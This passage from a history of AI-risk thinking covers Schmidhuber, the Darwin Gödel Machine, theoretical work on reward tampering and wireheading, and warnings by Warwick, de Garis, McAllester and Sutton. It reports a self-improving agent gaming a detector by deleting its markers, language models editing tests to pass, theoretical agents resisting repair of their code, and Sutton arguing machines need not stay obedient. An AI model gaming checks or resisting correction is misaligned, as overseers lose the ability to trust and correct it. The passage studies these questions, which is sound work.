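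Schmidhuber's essay *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012) was a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had analysed the argument for an intelligence explosion. Schmidhuber complained that many people in the debate did not know how far research on self-improving AI had come. In a book chapter, Schmidhuber (2012) argued that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years had shrunk exponentially and seemed to reach zero within a few decades, though he asked whether this pattern was only an effect of how people remember the past.

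By the time of the Reddit session in 2015, Schmidhuber called Stuart Russell's concerns reasonable, but this is evidence about his later views, and he offered no programme of safety research. According to FastML, he guessed that there was no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans that pursued their own goals. He hoped there would be few conflicts, because very clever AIs would be interested in one another and not in people, just as people mostly ignore ants. He saw no reason for advanced robots to care about "our puny territory", since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and most of the solar system suits robots better than humans.

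Robots that were indifferent to humans could still harm them, just as people destroy ant nests when they build roads. A robot civilization would have to start on Earth, where its first factories would need land and power that people were already using. If it later built collectors around the Sun, it could leave Earth its share of the light and lose only a tiny fraction of the total, but it would still need a reason to do so. When someone asked whether it would be best not to publish a recipe for self-improving machines, Schmidhuber asked in return whether it would be better for just one person to have it. He thought the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans, because their goals are similar enough to clash.

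Schmidhuber's attitude was closer to welcome than to concern or indifference. He accepted most of the case for worrying: people would lose control, machines might improve very quickly, and some would have goals that conflicted with human ones. Yet he called himself an optimist and kept working towards such machines. In later remarks collected by organism.earth, he predicted that tools would become "true AIs with their own goals" and spread through the galaxy, and said it was a privilege to witness the beginning. Moravec's attitude was similar, though he put more effort into persuading people that the machines would be their children.

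Schmidhuber has not become more worried since. In 2023, when other well-known researchers were calling for a pause, he told interviewers that nobody could or should stop AI research and that hydrogen bombs were a greater danger. In a more recent *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicted that a data centre worth $500 billion would be worth $5 billion ten years later, so everyone would own cheap, powerful AI and a few large companies would not control it. That may help prevent a monopoly, but it would also produce many competing machines, which by his own account makes it hopeless to ensure that all of them are friendly.

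### Testing instead of proving

Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine that requires a proof before it changes its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead. They started with one simple program that used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write and edit code. In each round, their system picked a program from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The program used records of its own performance to propose a new feature, then added it to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive.

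Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, and the gains came from better editing tools and methods such as making several attempts and choosing the best. The gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the tasks with the original program and 59.5% with the improved one. Performance dropped twice along the line of programs that led to the best version, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have missed it.

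Testing finds improvements that nobody could prove, but it gives much weaker assurance than proof. Zhang and colleagues tested even the most promising versions on only 200 tasks. A change that caused a disaster once in 10,000 uses would get through 200 tests unnoticed about 98% of the time. They warned that errors could grow from one generation to the next if their tests left out something people cared about. They ran the programs in isolation with time limits, and did not let them alter the procedure that chose and tested new versions.

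Later systems have moved closer to Schmidhuber's original idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a program partly by how well its descendants perform, as a rough substitute for proving that a change will be good in the long run. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, a part that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed.

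Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system for safety. Language models sometimes claim to have run a test when they haven't, so the researchers asked the system to reduce such false claims and scored it with an automatic detector. Against its instructions, one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for. Schmidhuber's proof requirement would not have prevented this. If the utility function is the detector's score, a Gödel machine could prove that removing the markers is an improvement.

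## What did theorists prove about agents that can tamper with their own rewards?

Omohundro's chess robot could overwrite its count of wins, and a Gödel machine scored by a detector could fool the detector. Between about 2001 and 2014, a handful of researchers tried to define goals that a machine could not satisfy by this kind of tampering. Most of them studied idealized agents like Hutter's AIXI, because they could work out what such an agent would do from its definition alone. They proved fewer theorems than a reader might expect from their notation, but they found flaws in several plausible designs, and one researcher publicly withdrew his own design.

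### Happiness and its signs

Bill Hibbard was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who worked on displaying scientific data. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for computer graphics researchers, he predicted intelligent machines within about 100 years. He shared some of Bill Joy's fears but thought people would never ban such machines, because the prospect of wealth without work was too tempting. He also didn't trust rules like Asimov's, because a clever machine might search them for loopholes as a lawyer would.

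Hibbard proposed giving the machines an emotion instead. Engineers would start with simple programs that learned to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recognizer into much more powerful machines as their source of reward. Hibbard did recognize one danger in maximizing average happiness. If five people rate their happiness at 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, the average is 7.6, and a machine could raise it to 9 by letting the unhappy person die.

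In May 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the goal of Hibbard's machine, and so would an imaginary happiness drug. He added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world that connected happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

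But Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound, whereas his machine would get its reward from the sound. A better model of the world would only help it learn which recordings produced that reward.

Yudkowsky later changed the mannequins to molecular smiley faces, and Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognizers would be more accurate than people and wouldn't be fooled. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, replied that accuracy on familiar examples was not enough. If the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts a molecular smiley face as a smile fits them just as perfectly as a rule that doesn't. He illustrated this with a story, which he said might not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because they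 had photographed the tanks in cloudy weather. He also argued that even a flawless recognizer of human smiles would not help, since a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

Current image-recognition systems can usually tell a drawing of a smile from a smiling person, as Hibbard expected. But researchers can still fool them with small, deliberate changes to a picture, and a machine that maximized a recognizer's output would search for such changes. Yudkowsky's point about wired faces doesn't depend on recognition errors.

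Hibbard eventually conceded something close to that point. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Hutter and a younger theorist, Daniel Dewey, with describing the general problem. He still thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the smiley faces, though he called that argument moot.

### The delusion box

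Mark Ring of the Dalle Molle Institute and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris examined this general problem in two papers from 2011, which won a prize named after Ray Solomonoff. The theory of AIXI treats an agent as if it stood outside the world and only exchanged messages with it. A real machine's sensors and memory are part of the world, so the machine may be able to alter them. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* represents this possibility with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its own observations before receiving them.

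At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program, d, to the box. If the world returns the observation oₑ, the agent receives

o = d(oₑ)

At first, the program d leaves the agent's observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that outputs any observations the agent chooses. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with this option.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
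|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Reports the highest possible reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, as early as possible | Reports those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Reports something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible | Does not keep using it |

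Suppose the reward-seeking agent can receive rewards from 0 to 1, earns an average of 0.5 from honest work, and assigns probability p to the box existing. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least p. If it works honestly, it can expect at most 0.5p + (1 − p), which generously assumes that work earns the full reward if there is no box. At p = 0.9, these come to 0.9 and 0.55, so the agent uses the box. In general, it will do so once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is its average reward from honest work. This threshold is two thirds for r = 0.5 and about 91% for r = 0.9. Raising the reward for honest work therefore postpones the tampering but doesn't prevent it, provided that the agent can become sure enough by exploring that the box exists.

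The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. For example, reaching the goal in ten steps is worth 1/1,024, while faking the right observations in three steps is worth 1/8. Trying the box is then worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compared the reward-seeking agent to a drug user who keeps all his faculties. The agent falsifies only its reward, so it can still see and reason about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they can no longer see the real world.

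The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't tamper with its own observations because it would learn almost nothing from ones it had written itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that this agent might be the best basis for general AI. It behaves as designed, but hardly anyone would want a powerful machine designed this way. It has no reason to cure a disease, and it has a reason to experiment on people whenever it can't predict the result.

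Most of these results are not theorems. Ring and Orseau called them "statements" and supported them with "arguments". They assumed that the agent has already explored enough to discover the box and that it maximizes the reward it observes. They also noted that making the agent a Gödel machine would not stop it from using the box.

### Tampering and survival

Ring and Orseau considered agents whose programs could change, and gave a reason to doubt that a machine that deludes itself would be harmless.

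The companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, considers agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read that code. One test offered an enormous reward to any agent that turned itself into a simpleton, a program that repeats one action forever. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, an agent that maximizes utility should accept if the offer is genuine, because it can't earn as much any other way. But if it has misread the situation, it gets very little and, as a simpleton, can't change course.

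*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also let the world change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau introduced a survival agent, which earns a point for every step on which its original code is intact. They compared it with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box and can be replaced only by a simpleton agent whose box is set to report no reward. The best strategy is the same for both agents. The reward-seeking agent already gives itself the maximum reward at every step, so the world can change its total only by replacing it. Over 100 steps it earns 100 points if it stays intact and 60 if it is replaced after step 60.

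Engineers who noticed that a machine had stopped doing its job would want to repair it by changing its code, and the machine would have a reason to prevent them. Ring and Orseau suggested that before retreating into its delusions, a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". Omohundro had argued that a chess robot would protect itself in order to go on winning games, but Ring and Orseau's agent would protect itself even though it had abandoned its job.

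The theorists showed the exact match only for a special case with two possible programs. They suggested, but did not prove, that an agent still learning about its world would behave similarly. Self-protection could also keep an agent from learning about its world. If an action deletes a survival agent's code for one step before the world restores it, the agent may never try that action again, even if the action later becomes harmless and useful.

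### An agent that learns what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, started from the same weakness in reward-seeking agents. An agent built to collect reward will change the world to get it, whether or not it achieves what its designers wanted. Dewey, who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested giving the agent a set of possible utility functions and letting it learn which one was right. It would choose the action a with the highest value of

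V(a) = Σ(h) P(h | a) × Σ(U) P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is one possible complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history after action a. U is one candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given that history. Reward no longer has value in itself, but the agent can treat it as evidence about what people want.

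*Value learners & wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone gets one point for bringing a sandwich to its customer, and it estimates a 70% chance that she is at work and a 30% chance that she is at home. If it flies straight to her office, it can expect 0.7 points. If it first gets her location from her phone, which loses it 0.05 points, it can expect 0.95. It therefore checks her location first, although nobody gave it a separate goal of finding out what she wants.

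Now suppose a locked lobby makes half of the office deliveries fail. Asking honestly is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.6. If the drone can hack the phone so that it always reports "home", and its learning rule treats the phone's report as true, the drone can expect 0.95 by hacking the phone and flying to the house, even if it is empty. Armstrong named this fault in *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015). An agent that can influence which values it learns may steer itself towards those that are easiest to satisfy. He also described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

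Dewey's formula does not force the drone to cheat. The history h includes the drone's own actions, so a good learning rule would ignore a report from a phone that the drone had hacked. But the designers must supply that rule, P(U | h), and this is most of the difficulty, because they would have to anticipate every kind of false evidence or find a general way to exclude it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general way. ("Wireheading" is a common name for reward tampering, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.) Their agent makes two predictions about any state s that an action might lead to. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe the reward r there. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the reward the state deserves, given what the agent believes about people's values. It may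 take only actions for which the two agree:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

An agent that has no idea which chess positions count as wins might give rewards of 1, 0 and −1 each a one in three chance of being deserved. If it rigged its sensor, it would be certain of observing 1. Its prediction of the reward it would observe would then disagree with its prediction of the reward it deserved, so the rule would forbid the action. The agent can still learn from what it observes. Everitt and Hutter compared this to looking for milk: deciding to open the fridge should not change your opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing some should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a photograph of milk in front of your eyes.

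They proved that an agent following this rule has no incentive to tamper, but only for a simplified setting where it takes one action and receives one reward. The proof also requires the two predictions to agree whenever the agent isn't tampering. Researchers still didn't know how to give a machine beliefs that reliably meet this condition.

### Utility in the world, not in the senses

Hibbard tried a different repair, which he took from his own experience as a dog owner. When his dogs were out of sight, he could still judge that they were reasonably happy, because he relied on his idea of what they were doing and not on what he could see. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave an agent the same ability. It would learn a model of the world, q, and calculate the utility of a history as

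u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Each z is one way the hidden parts of the world might have behaved. P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h, z) is how good z would be.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent essentially has to predict the position of a switch. The switch holds its position for four steps and is then reset at random, and the agent scores a point for each correct prediction. If it watches the switch, it will be right on three steps out of four and have an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to hide the switch, its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent faced a similar task and chose delusion, because it scored points for predicting its own observations rather than the switch itself.

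Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this only for two examples and had not proved it for a broad class of agents. The reasoning also requires the world to be partly unpredictable. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe the world, though it would gain nothing from deceiving itself either. A more serious problem is that designers have to define utility before they know what the agent's model will contain. If they want the agent to keep John Smith healthy, it must find things in its model that correspond to John Smith and to health. Everitt and Hutter pointed out that this may be very hard if the model is a neural network that its designers can't read.

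He also proved that an agent won't rewrite its utility function if it changes its program only for a definite improvement and if nothing else can read or alter that program. Schmidhuber and Omohundro had reached similar conclusions. But Ring and Orseau had dropped the second condition, and people can reach the hardware that holds a real machine's program.

A utility function defined on the world still leaves the mistake of 2001, since people are part of the world. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replaced his old proposal with two systems. One would learn a model of the world, including everyone's values, but take no actions of its own. Weaker AI systems, kept separate from one another, would talk to people on its behalf. The other system would act, and would score each possible future by asking simulated versions of present-day people to rate it:

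u = (1/N) × Σ(d) f(rating of the future by person d as she is now)

N is the number of people, and f makes it more valuable to raise a low rating than a high one. Suppose a drug would make someone rate any life at 1, but today she rates a drugged life at 0.1. The machine would use her current rating of 0.1, so it could not raise its score by changing her standards.

This removes the direct incentive to alter people's values, but the simulated people would judge a future by briefly exploring its sights and sounds. A future could seem delightful on a short visit but be horrible to live in, and a machine that maximized the ratings might well find one like that. This is close to Yudkowsky's original objection, which was about smiles rather than ratings.

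Fixed standards also go out of date. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first posted online in 2014, Hibbard (2015) asked whether anyone would want to be governed by the prejudices of past centuries. He wanted the machine to relearn people's values periodically. But a machine that maximizes its current utility function has a reason to cancel the next update. To address this conflict, Hibbard proposed a further design in which the machine models itself. He admitted that the whole scheme was "collectivist and intrusive" and did not suit his political instincts. By then he listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, as one of his two affiliations.

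### From a small conference to language models

The theorists presented most of this work at the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, whose first meeting, in 2008, included a talk by Omohundro. The 2011 meeting, in Mountain View, California, received 103 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones, according to the publisher's description. Only three of those 54 papers, two by Ring and Orseau and one by Dewey, analysed mathematically how an agent might thwart its designers.

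In December 2012, the Future of Humanity Institute brought the conference to Oxford and added a companion meeting on the effects and risks of general AI. Hibbard presented his two-system design there, and the companion meeting produced the journal issue that Müller edited, which included Omohundro's proposal for restricted systems. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) dropped another convenient assumption from their 2011 work, that an infinitely fast computer outside the world ran the agents' code. In the new model, the world itself ran the code, with limited time and space. They offered a more realistic definition of intelligence but did not propose a safe design.

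Larger conferences took little notice before 2015. The AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, but Hibbard recalled that it dealt almost entirely with systems based on logic rather than learning. Armstrong presented his paper on value selection at an AAAI workshop in January 2015. In 2020, the association's main conference published *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which cites Ring and Orseau for the view that AIXI would eventually hijack its reward. By then, Orseau and Tom Everitt had both joined DeepMind.

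This neglect was understandable, because no program in 2011 could tamper with its own reward signal unless somebody set it up to. Researchers already knew that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles would learn to turn in circles, but they treated such failures as mistakes in the reward that a more careful designer could correct. Ring and Orseau were describing an agent that could tamper with the reward signal itself, so no correction would help.

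Language models can now tamper with their own rewards, at least in a limited sense. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that other programs score, and often give them access to the computer that does the scoring. Some models have passed programming tests by editing the tests or the scoring code instead of fixing the program. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied when models do this, how to detect it, and whether a model that learns to cheat in training also behaves worse elsewhere.

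These cases show that reward tampering does not require superintelligence, but they don't fully confirm the 2011 arguments. Ring and Orseau's agent tampers because it is defined to maximize observed reward. A language model, by contrast, is trained by reinforcing whatever behaviour scored well, so it may learn to cheat, to do the work properly, or to cheat only when a check seems unlikely. Nobody can predict from the mathematics how often each will happen. Hibbard's repair is also hard to apply to such a model, because nobody yet knows how to find everything people care about in its internal picture of the world and define a utility function on that.

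## Which other professors spoke up, and what did they want done?

The researchers who studied reward tampering wrote for a few dozen specialists. Other professors voiced their worries in newspapers, on television or on their own web pages, and used much less mathematics. They all expected machines to surpass people. Some wanted only a public discussion, while Richard Sutton came to think that people should stop trying to stay in charge.

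### Kevin Warwick's war machines

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in March 1997. The next day, he summarized its argument for other academics in *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that people dominate the Earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, not because they are stronger or faster. Machines would become far more intelligent than people, whether or not they were ever conscious, and would therefore dominate them. He told his readers to prepare for slavery and "human farms".

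Warwick was more persuasive about why people might not switch a dangerous machine off. He imagined a defence network that launches missiles and pilotless planes without waiting for a human order. An intelligent network might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one too. Neither country could safely switch its own network off, because that would leave it exposed to the other's. Unlike the people in Good's 1970 scenario, who trusted the machine, the people in Warwick's understand the danger and still have a good reason to leave it on. His farms are harder to believe in, since machines that could outdo people at everything would have little use for human labour.

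Some reviewers answered the claim itself. In a fairly sympathetic review in a cybernetics journal, *In the Mind of the Machine* (1999), A. M. Andrew observed that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes his conclusion nearly true by definition. Andrew also thought a takeover was less likely than Warwick's comparison of machines with unaided human brains suggested, because a breakaway group of machines would face people who still had loyal machines on their side. John Durant complained in the *New Statesman* that Warwick wrote as if Deep Blue had deliberately let Kasparov win their 1996 match, and asked why someone who believed all this went on building robots.

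Andrew's point about loyal machines is a good one, but it assumes that those machines would not share the rebels' faults. If a country ran all its defences on one design and that design failed, it might have few loyal machines left. Andrew was more worried about disasters short of a takeover, such as an unforeseen bug in a system that everyone depended on. He called the book timely.

Warwick's timeline was too short. According to the publisher's description of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997), he had built robots with the brain power of a wasp, and robots could match human intelligence within ten years. His robots, which he called the Seven Dwarfs, avoided obstacles and looked for somewhere to recharge.

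The anger of Warwick's colleagues had more to do with publicity. In 2000 the Royal Institution invited him to give its Christmas Lectures for young people. Some scientists called him a "buffoon", Times Higher Education reported. The committee of Britain's oldest AI society protested in an article by its member Simon Colton. *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000) called Warwick "a masterful self-publicist". Warwick had declared himself a cyborg after having a microchip implanted under his skin, and Colton pointed out that a badge on his shirt would have worked just as well. The committee considered complaining to the advertising regulator because the Royal Institution had described Warwick as an AI expert, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Warwick replied that the lectures were meant to excite children about science. The Royal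 Institution had received 28 complaints, some of them very similar to each other.

Colton had reason to object to Warwick's certainty, but he gave no argument that machines would not take over. He wrote that most AI researchers disagreed with Warwick and that they refrained from predicting AI's long-term future. If they had not worked out a forecast of their own, their disagreement was weak evidence against Warwick's.

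In 1997 Warwick proposed an international treaty against the proliferation of such machines, which would have restricted research like his own. In a later book (reviewed in *Slaves of the machines*, Times Higher Education), he wrote instead that people's only hope was to become cyborgs, a plan that called for more such research.

### Hugo de Garis's war between people

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and later in China, expected people to fight one another before any machine attacked them. He first wrote about the politics of ultra-intelligent machines in May 1989, in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a paper for a philosophy journal (de Garis, 1990). An "artilect" is an artificial intellect. He published a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005 and condensed it for the 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence.

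According to that summary, de Garis's *The Artilect War* divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who want to prevent it; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. The Terrans fear that artilects will come to regard people as pests. Because a finished artilect would easily defeat them, they have to attack the Cosmists before one is built. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves.

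De Garis calculated how superior the artilects would be. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that carry up to ten signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. If engineers could store one bit on each atom and switch it in a quadrillionth of a second, a hand-held machine would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. One the size of an asteroid would process 10⁵², which is 10³⁶ times the brain's figure. This ratio compares switching speeds, not intelligence. De Garis conceded in the same paper that the best supercomputers had nearly reached the brain's figure but were nowhere near intelligent. He also wrongly expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020.

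De Garis put the death toll in the billions by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (one million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. He also asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the votes usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. But he noticed that most people, himself included, felt strongly drawn to both sides, and people that torn don't usually start wars.

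De Garis was as easy to criticise for showmanship as Warwick. His paper ends with a section on publicity, which tells readers how to find a BBC programme where he argued with the more optimistic Ray Kurzweil. He was also starting a four-year, three-million-yuan project to build an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks. He asked only that philosophers found a new field, "artilect ethics", not that anyone stop such work. Neither he nor Warwick is on the list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

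### David McAllester's servants

David McAllester, whose research had influenced Deep Blue's algorithms, attracted far less attention than Warwick for a claim nearly as alarming. He told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, which he called an "incredibly dangerous scenario". In 2009, when he led a group on long-term control for the AAAI's study, he said this could happen within a couple of decades. He was less definite on his blog, where he quoted John McCarthy's estimate that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years.

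In 2014 McAllester proposed the "servant mission". The fullest version is in his lecture slides, *AI Safety* (McAllester, 2024). Each advanced AI's only fundamental goal would be to carry out one particular person's requests within the law. The law would ban every other kind of artificial general intelligence. A servant could not own property or sign contracts, and its owner could read its thoughts.

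McAllester wanted each AI to serve a particular person within the law. If you wanted to buy a neighbour's field, your AI could research prices and bargain hard, but it would not be allowed to forge a deed, and you would answer in court if it did. Your neighbour's AI would check the contract. McAllester thought that this rivalry would limit anyone's power, and that society could rein in all the AIs at once by changing the law. He considered serving a person's requests a clearer goal than Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and requests are certainly easier to identify.

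McAllester also listed objections to his own plan. One was that servants would still have the drives Omohundro described, to protect themselves and gather resources. He replied that owners share these aims, since people want their servants to keep working and to make them richer. This may reassure owners, but not the people around them. Owners are not entirely safe either, because a machine that exists to fulfil requests could do better by influencing which requests it gets, much as the sandwich drone in the previous section could gain by hacking its customer's phone.

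McAllester saw no alternative to stating goals in ordinary language, and called its interpretation "a deep problem". He would leave the definition of artificial general intelligence to the courts, which already handle vague terms like "intent" and "assault". But courts usually refine such terms after somebody has been hurt, and McAllester was planning for machines that might do irreversible harm. The phrase "within the law" also depends on the laws being good, and would not restrain the servant of a dictator who writes them himself.

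In 2024 he thought the models of the time were safe because they finished each task in one response and then waited for another. He called a system "agentive" if it pursued a goal through many rounds of dealing with others, and he thought such systems were inevitable because a company or an army run by one would beat its rivals. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his reason for thinking models were safe has weakened.

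### Two colleagues at Imperial College

Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, worried about what his peers would think. In his first note, dated November 2006 in a news archive that Kim posted, he asked whether superhuman AI was really coming in the next 20 to 30 years. From March 2008 to January 2012 he kept a web page, *Singularity Indicators*, which he introduced as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". He wrote that he was not "in the super-optimistic camp", and he wanted scientists and the public to talk about the subject. Many of his indicators, such as file-sharing software, an automated supermarket warehouse and his new smartphone, were weak evidence for superhuman AI.

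In July 2011 Davison raised the subject with leading roboticists at a meeting in Berlin, and most were highly sceptical. Robots could barely handle everyday objects, and the roboticists didn't see how faster computers would change that. Davison replied on his page that nobody could say much about what such computers would do until they existed, and that general AI might be "just a question of scale". He turned out to be largely right about language, though the roboticists were right that handling objects would stay difficult for years.

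That same month he watched a documentary featuring Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI pioneer who had become a critic of the field. The researchers in the film seemed to give little thought to where their work might lead, and he recognized his own profession in them. He shared many of Weizenbaum's fears but doubted that stopping dangerous projects was the answer.

Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial, supervised a doctoral student with Davison, and in April 2011 the two went to see a film about Kurzweil. Shanahan's book *The Technological Singularity* came out in August 2015, just after the period when most researchers dismissed the subject. Its publisher's blurb describes a possibly very rapid step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which would be both an existential threat and an existential opportunity. Some superhuman machines might help people and others might go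 rogue. Shanahan wanted people to imagine both outcomes so that they could bring about the better one. He committed himself to much less than Warwick did in his forecast, which is probably one reason he caused no comparable row.

### Richard Sutton's successors

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, spoke at the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015. He said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present. The machines "will not be under our control", he said, and would both compete and cooperate with people. He also warned that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. That warning counts against McAllester's plan only if the machines have a goal besides serving, and McAllester intended to give them no other goal. Sutton had in mind machines that learn for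 themselves what to pursue.

In 2015 Sutton still wanted legal and political safeguards, but by 2023 he was questioning whether AI should always share human goals. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reports a discussion in which Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human aims are the best ones, and wrong to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so people and machines could too. He made an exception for systems like self-driving cars, but thought some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and eventually our "successors". Like Moravec, who had welcomed succession because he expected robots to carry on human culture, Sutton wanted people to celebrate AI as an extension of their civilization.

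People coexist partly because no one is strong enough to ignore everyone else, but a superintelligent machine might be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who took part in the discussion, said there were almost no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of deliberate extermination, but people have driven many species to extinction by hunting them or taking over their land, usually without meaning to.

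Sutton has since opposed controls more directly. At a conference in Edmonton, he said that calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements or restrict computing power were driven by fear, and compared them to limits on speech and to tariffs (The Logic, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*). The comparison suits a general pause better than a safety requirement, because governments also decide centrally whether an aircraft may carry passengers, and few people regard that as a threat to freedom. In *The future of AI*, an undated abstract for a talk, Sutton called AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and said people should embrace it with courage and pride.

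In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't consider large language models a path to intelligence, because they have no real goals and don't learn from what happens to them. He also gave four reasons why succession was inevitable: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. McAllester meant his ban on machines owning property to block the last of these steps.

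Sutton is now trying to build such machines. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported that in July 2026 he left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab, which aims for AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. That is roughly the power a human brain uses. He described the design in Shanghai the same week. According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, its agent would learn only from its actions, observations and rewards, and would be completely free to set its own intermediate problems. Omohundro had warned about such intermediate aims. Sutton admitted that he couldn't yet build the whole design. Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, reported that he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence in depth by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

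### Similar forecasts, different remedies

Most of those who gave dates expected superhuman machines roughly between 2025 and 2050, though Warwick expected them sooner. These similar forecasts can't explain why their remedies differed so much. McAllester and Sutton disagreed about whether a machine could have interests that people ought to respect. A law denying machines property is a sensible precaution if they can't have such interests, but if they can, it might be unjust and, in Sutton's view, dangerous. Davison and Shanahan left such questions open and asked for discussion, which didn't require settling them.

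*AI Researchers On AI Risk* concluded in May 2015 that believers and sceptics largely agreed that a few bright people should start preliminary research, without panic or bans. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, repeated this conclusion for the Future of Life Institute and found it encouraging. It was a fair description of McAllester, Davison and Shanahan, but not of Warwick, who had wanted a treaty. It also hid how much the believers disagreed about the purpose of the research. McAllester wanted to find out how to keep machines obedient, while Sutton, on the same list of believers, would later argue that people shouldn't ask machines to be obedient.

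## How did Stuart Russell turn the worry into a research problem?

Stuart Russell, like McAllester, wanted machines that would serve people. But he thought AI researchers had made their mistake much earlier, when they defined machine intelligence. Russell and Peter Norvig had taught most of them that definition through their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What if we do succeed?", and Russell took almost twenty years to find an answer that other researchers could work on.

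### From a joke to a warning

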